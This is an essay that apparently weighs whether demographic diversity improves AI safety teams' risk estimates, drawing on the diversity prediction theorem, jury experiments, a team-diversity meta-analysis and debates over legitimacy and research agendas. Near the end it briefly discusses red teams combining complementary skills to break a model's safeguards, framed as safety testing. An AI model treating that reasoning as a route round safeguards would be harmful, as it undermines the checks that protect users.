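The group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and applies it to averaged forecasts from several AI models.

Suppose half of a safety team estimates a 4% chance that a new model would give useful help to someone making a weapon, and the other half estimates 12%. The pooled estimate is 8%. If the truth is 10%, the members' average squared error is (36 + 4) / 2 = 20, the variance of their estimates is 16, and the group's squared error is 20 − 16 = 4. The pooled estimate is off by 2 points, which is better than the average member but no better than the half who said 12%. If the truth is 14%, the average squared error is 52 and the group's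 is 52 − 16 = 36. The pooled estimate is then off by 6 points, while the 12% estimate is off by 2.

A group's average estimate is more accurate than its average member whenever members disagree, whatever the truth is. Averaging is therefore sensible when nobody knows which half of the team is closer to the truth. It doesn't follow that everyone should defer to the average, and *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* argues against that inference.

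More disagreement doesn't guarantee a better estimate either. If the truth is 10% and a third group of the same size says 40%, the variance rises from 16 to 238, but the pooled estimate moves from 8% to almost 19%. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the more varied of two groups is sure to be more accurate only if the members of both groups have the same average error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which the variance more than triples and the squared error becomes over forty times larger. In the simulations in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012), changes that made a group more varied also made its members less accurate.

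A formula in slides by Scott Page, a social scientist who has written widely on the value of diversity, comes closer to the idea of shared errors:

$$\text{expected squared error} = B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\text{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\text{Cov}$$

Here *B* is the members' average bias, Var is the average variance of their estimates, and Cov measures how much their errors rise and fall together. If ten unbiased people each typically miss by 6 points and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their pooled estimate typically misses by about 4.4 points. With a correlation of 0.2, it misses by about 3.2. Adding hundreds more people with the same shared errors would barely improve on 4.4, so a group's makeup can matter more than its size.

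But changing the gender mix would probably have a smaller effect than that. If women's estimates are 0.35 standard deviations higher than men's, replacing half of an all-male panel with women raises the average by about 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly one percentage point in this example. That makes the average more accurate only if the men's estimate was too low.

### Mock juries and work teams

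The identity takes people's estimates as fixed, but people may think differently depending on who else is in the group. Sommers (2006) tested this in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* with 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Most participants were recruited while on jury duty. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white and two Black members. Each jury watched a half-hour summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexually assaulting two white victims, then deliberated for up to an hour.

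| Average | All-white juries | Mixed juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of deliberation | 38 | 51 |
| Case facts discussed | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| Factual errors | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Errors nobody corrected | about 2.5 | 1.4 |
| New facts raised per white juror | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Errors per white juror | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Much of the improvement came from the white jurors. Before anyone had spoken, 33.8% of them favoured a guilty verdict in mixed juries, compared with 50.5% in all-white ones. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice, which made them more careful, but the study did not test this explanation directly.

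If that explanation is right, the benefit may not extend to subjects with no obvious connection to race. Sommers doubts that white jurors would worry about prejudice when judging a white defendant. Engineers estimating whether a model could help design a pathogen may also have nothing to prompt that worry.

The experiment also can't show whether mixed juries reached better verdicts. Only one of the 29 juries convicted, and Sommers had no independent measure of the correct verdict. The assistants who counted the errors could see the jurors' race, although they didn't know what Sommers expected to find.

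Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera came closer to testing accuracy by showing 433 people either a stronger or a weaker case. According to Bergold's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, racially diverse juries discussed the evidence at a more advanced level but were no better than non-diverse juries at telling the two cases apart. Both diverse and non-diverse juries reached verdicts that fitted the strength of the evidence, so there may have been little room for improvement.

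The evidence is more favourable for a task with correct answers. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people traded in an artificial property market. In both Southeast Asia and North America, ethnically mixed groups priced the properties more accurately than homogeneous ones and were less prone to bubbles. The traders couldn't see each other and communicated only by buying and selling, so discussion can't explain the result. Traders in mixed groups may have been slower to copy each other's mistakes, which is the kind of benefit the accuracy argument predicts.

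In ordinary workplaces, the average benefit of team diversity is close to zero. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The correlation with performance was 0.014 for demographic diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity (such as differences in education) and 0.042 for job-related diversity (such as differences in function). With a correlation of 0.014, the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.4 times in 100.

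Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the underlying correlations for demographic diversity vary widely around the average, with most between −0.18 and 0.21. Few of the demographic results concerned race, and nearly half of all the results came from management teams. The results also measure performance at work rather than accuracy about risk. Still, they are a good reason to doubt that changing a safety team's demographics would by itself make its estimates much better.

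### The exposure argument

People who bear a harm see evidence of it early. AI harms fall unevenly across society, and the people who build AI systems often escape the ones that fall on others, so a team without anyone who has experienced a harm may find out about it late. Being quick to notice one kind of harm does not necessarily make someone a better judge of risk in general.

Sommers's jury study supports part of this argument. Black jurors raised more than twice as many new race-related issues as jurors in all-white groups did (0.80 each, compared with 0.35). The makeup of the group also affected how jurors responded when someone mentioned racism. In all five all-white juries where it came up, another juror objected that it wasn't relevant, compared with two of the nine mixed juries where it came up.

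This argument doesn't require a group's members to agree, since one person who recognises a problem may be enough. US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that excluding a group from juries removes a perspective that may have "unsuspected importance", even if the group's members would not vote as a class.

But people who report more harm aren't necessarily detecting it more accurately. STAR found that members of a targeted group flagged more hate speech than outsiders did, but it had no independent measure of who was right. This matters little for problems that colleagues can check, because a false alarm wastes a few hours while a missed fault may reach millions of users.

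The argument from experience is much weaker for catastrophes that have never happened, because a Black woman on a safety team has no more experience of an AI-designed pandemic than a white man does. Race and gender are also only rough guides to who has been exposed to existing harms. A well-paid engineer of any race may never have had an automated system reject a benefits claim, so a company worried about that harm should look for people who have.

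AI safety organisations can also consult people without employing them. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society points out that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have significant knowledge. Consulting these groups could also ease some of the burden on minority staff. Sommers criticises scholars for assuming that the benefits of racial diversity must come from minority members, which burdens those members with educating everyone else and sometimes implies that they all share one "minority experience".

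### The legitimacy argument

Deciding how much risk to accept involves values as well as facts. A company that releases a model imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and people are generally entitled to some say in the risks that others impose on them. If so, even a safety team that judges risks accurately lacks the authority to decide alone. This argument doesn't depend on the people at risk being better judges than the team.

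Robin Collin, a law professor, told Science News around 2000 that governments should adopt the most precautionary standard and follow the risk judgments of women and people of colour. These two recommendations were usually compatible for nuclear waste, but they may conflict for AI, because white adults were the racial group most likely to expect AI to harm society in Pew's 2026 survey. Anyone who wants to give people of colour more say over AI needs a reason other than greater caution, such as their greater exposure to some harms.

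The philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin opposed favouring any group and wanted experts to disclose what they know and don't know. In an experiment that Kazuya Nakayachi reported in 1998, people didn't trust a fictitious agency less when it admitted that it couldn't eliminate a risk, although risk researchers had long assumed that such candour would alarm the public. Disclosure can let people criticise a decision, but it doesn't give them power over it.

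A harder objection is that a woman who works on a safety team has no mandate from other women. They didn't choose her and can't remove her, and she owes duties to her employer. Supporters can reply that her presence may still make the team consider interests it would otherwise ignore. That is a reasonable hope, but she would then be a source of information or influence rather than a representative. Elected governments, regulators and public panels have a better claim to speak for people outside the company.

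Being included in a group doesn't guarantee influence over its decisions either. In *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,694 people whom researchers had randomly assigned to 449 mock juries. The juries decided how severely to punish companies whose conduct had injured someone, such as a secretary whose computer gave off harmful radiation.

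People of colour generally favoured harsher punishment. Jurors of every race privately moved in that direction when more people of colour sat on their jury, but the unanimous verdicts were no harsher. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* explains that anyone with unusual views had trouble changing the verdict, but that the disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for white jurors.

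Kim, Yang and Kim (2024), in *A comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"*, reproduced the main results but found no significant effect on private opinions after deliberation when they compared Black jurors with everyone else. The effect may therefore depend on which groups count as people of colour. For a safety team, the experiment suggests that who can block a decision, and whose objections go on record, may matter as much as who attends the meeting. But formal power isn't a complete solution, since every juror in the experiment already had a veto.

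The legitimacy argument also implies more than its supporters sometimes acknowledge. If a model could cause a global catastrophe, almost everyone is at risk, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. A team that matched the demographics of the United States would still leave out most of the people who, by this argument, should have a say.

### The agenda argument

Critics of the AI safety field argue that a narrow group decided which risks to study, and that the group's training and circumstances influenced its choice. They say a broader group would have given more weight to harms already under way.

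Lazar and Nelson (2023) made an influential version of this case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson formerly led the White House's science office. They wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar describes as studying an AI system's risks in the context of the social systems around it. For a medical chatbot, this would mean examining how hospitals use its advice and who loses access to a doctor, as well as how often the model is wrong.

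Their article appeared during a dispute between researchers in AI ethics, who mostly studied harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and researchers in AI safety, many of whom worried about catastrophe. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that critics said the letter paid too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The three also argue that dividing everyone into two camps misrepresents a more varied debate.

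The division shows in co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and reports that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of each field, because if one field had four-fifths of the researchers, 68% of random pairs would be within a field. But 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so few researchers seem well placed to raise one field's concerns in the other.

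People who put catastrophic risk first reply that a priority isn't wrong just because of the background of whoever set it. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Such a catastrophe would also kill the people AI ethics researchers want to protect. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss these risks as speculative.

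This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ignore catastrophe, but it doesn't fully answer the agenda argument. The 0.1% estimate is a judgment, often made by the same small community, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. How best to spend the next million dollars also depends on how much the money would reduce each risk, not just on expected deaths. Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts of how capable AI will become and how soon, so new evidence could shift priorities in either direction.

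One response is to define safety broadly. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights did this by including harms such as discrimination. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge every effort to reduce AI harm on its merits, whether it concerns bias or loss of control. That removes an arbitrary boundary, but someone still has to decide how much bias would justify moving a researcher off work on preventing catastrophe.

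Polls give little reason to assume that including more women or people of colour would change the agenda in the way critics expect. In 2023, Black Americans seemed somewhat more concerned than white Americans that AI would end the human race. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who rated AI's risks as high most often said that it would weaken human skills and relationships, which was not the main concern of either camp. The agenda argument is therefore a better reason to bring in sociologists, lawyers and ethics researchers, and to ask the public directly, than to change a team's gender ratio.

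### The case against selecting by demographics

Opponents can accept much of this and still oppose using race or gender to choose who judges risk. Demographics explain little of the disagreement among raters, and people who choose safety work may differ from the public whatever their demographics. A company that wants varied judgments could look for varied worldviews instead. In the 2004 survey, white men with opposite worldviews differed about twice as much over environmental hazards as white men and white women did. But asking applicants for their views on equality and free markets would tempt them to lie, and the company could use the answers to exclude critics.

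Another objection is that many questions have technical answers. Chemists can test whether a model's instructions for making a toxin work, and a more representative group without chemical training would add nothing to the result. This objection is decisive for such questions, but it doesn't apply to decisions about which toxins to test or how much residual risk to accept.

It is also somewhat demeaning to hire a person to express a group's supposed outlook. A company that hired a woman because it expected her to be cautious might wrongly treat her as failing at her job if she saw little danger in a model. Some opponents go further and hold that employers should never consider race. Others think past exclusion justifies considering it, and no study of accuracy can settle that disagreement.

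None of these objections is an argument against fair recruitment. Wallrich and colleagues note that the moral and legal case for equal opportunity doesn't depend on whether diverse teams perform better. A company that overlooks qualified women should stop, even if those women would estimate risk the same way as the men it hires.

### Thresholds, red-teaming and preferences

Setting a threshold for release requires a forecast and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. The forecast should above all be accurate, so the team needs people with relevant knowledge who don't all share the same blind spots. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* describes a procedure in which groups judge whether scientific findings will hold up. Participants first record independent judgments and later submit final ones, which tend to be more accurate. The organisers would like varied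 groups but acknowledge that the right balance between diversity and specialist knowledge is poorly understood.

Better forecasts don't settle whether to release a model, because squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Suppose the true risk in the weapons example is 10% and the company will hold back any model with an estimated risk above 9%. The pooled estimate of 8% and the higher estimate of 12% are equally accurate, but the company would release the model only if it used the pooled estimate. How cautious to be about such errors, and whether 9% is the right limit, are questions for the legitimacy argument.

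A red team's success depends on the faults its members find between them rather than on their average judgment. If one tester finds 30% of a model's faults, a weaker tester who finds a different 10% raises the total to 40%, while a second tester who finds the same 30% adds nothing.

Testers can also help each other past obstacles. Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that "diversity trumps ability" describes groups of this kind, and Romaniega gives a simple example. Suppose breaking a safeguard takes three steps, and one tester can do the first and third while another can do only the second. Together they would succeed, but two copies of the abler tester would fail.

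Romaniega objects that the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as progress and that nobody makes matters worse. Those assumptions are unrealistic in politics but more reasonable in red-teaming, where a failed attempt doesn't erase a colleague's success. Variety in technique may help most with breaking safeguards, and variety in experience of harm may help most with recognising prejudice or fraud.

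Preference raters often answer questions with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is too cruel or how blunt a chatbot should be. The legitimacy argument fits these questions well, and the case for matching raters to the people who will use or be affected by the system is strongest here. But if a reply recommends a dose of medicine, a pharmacist's judgment should count for more than the preferences of a representative sample. Raters of any background can also judge only the replies they see, so a varied pool can't make up for a harm that the people choosing the prompts left out.
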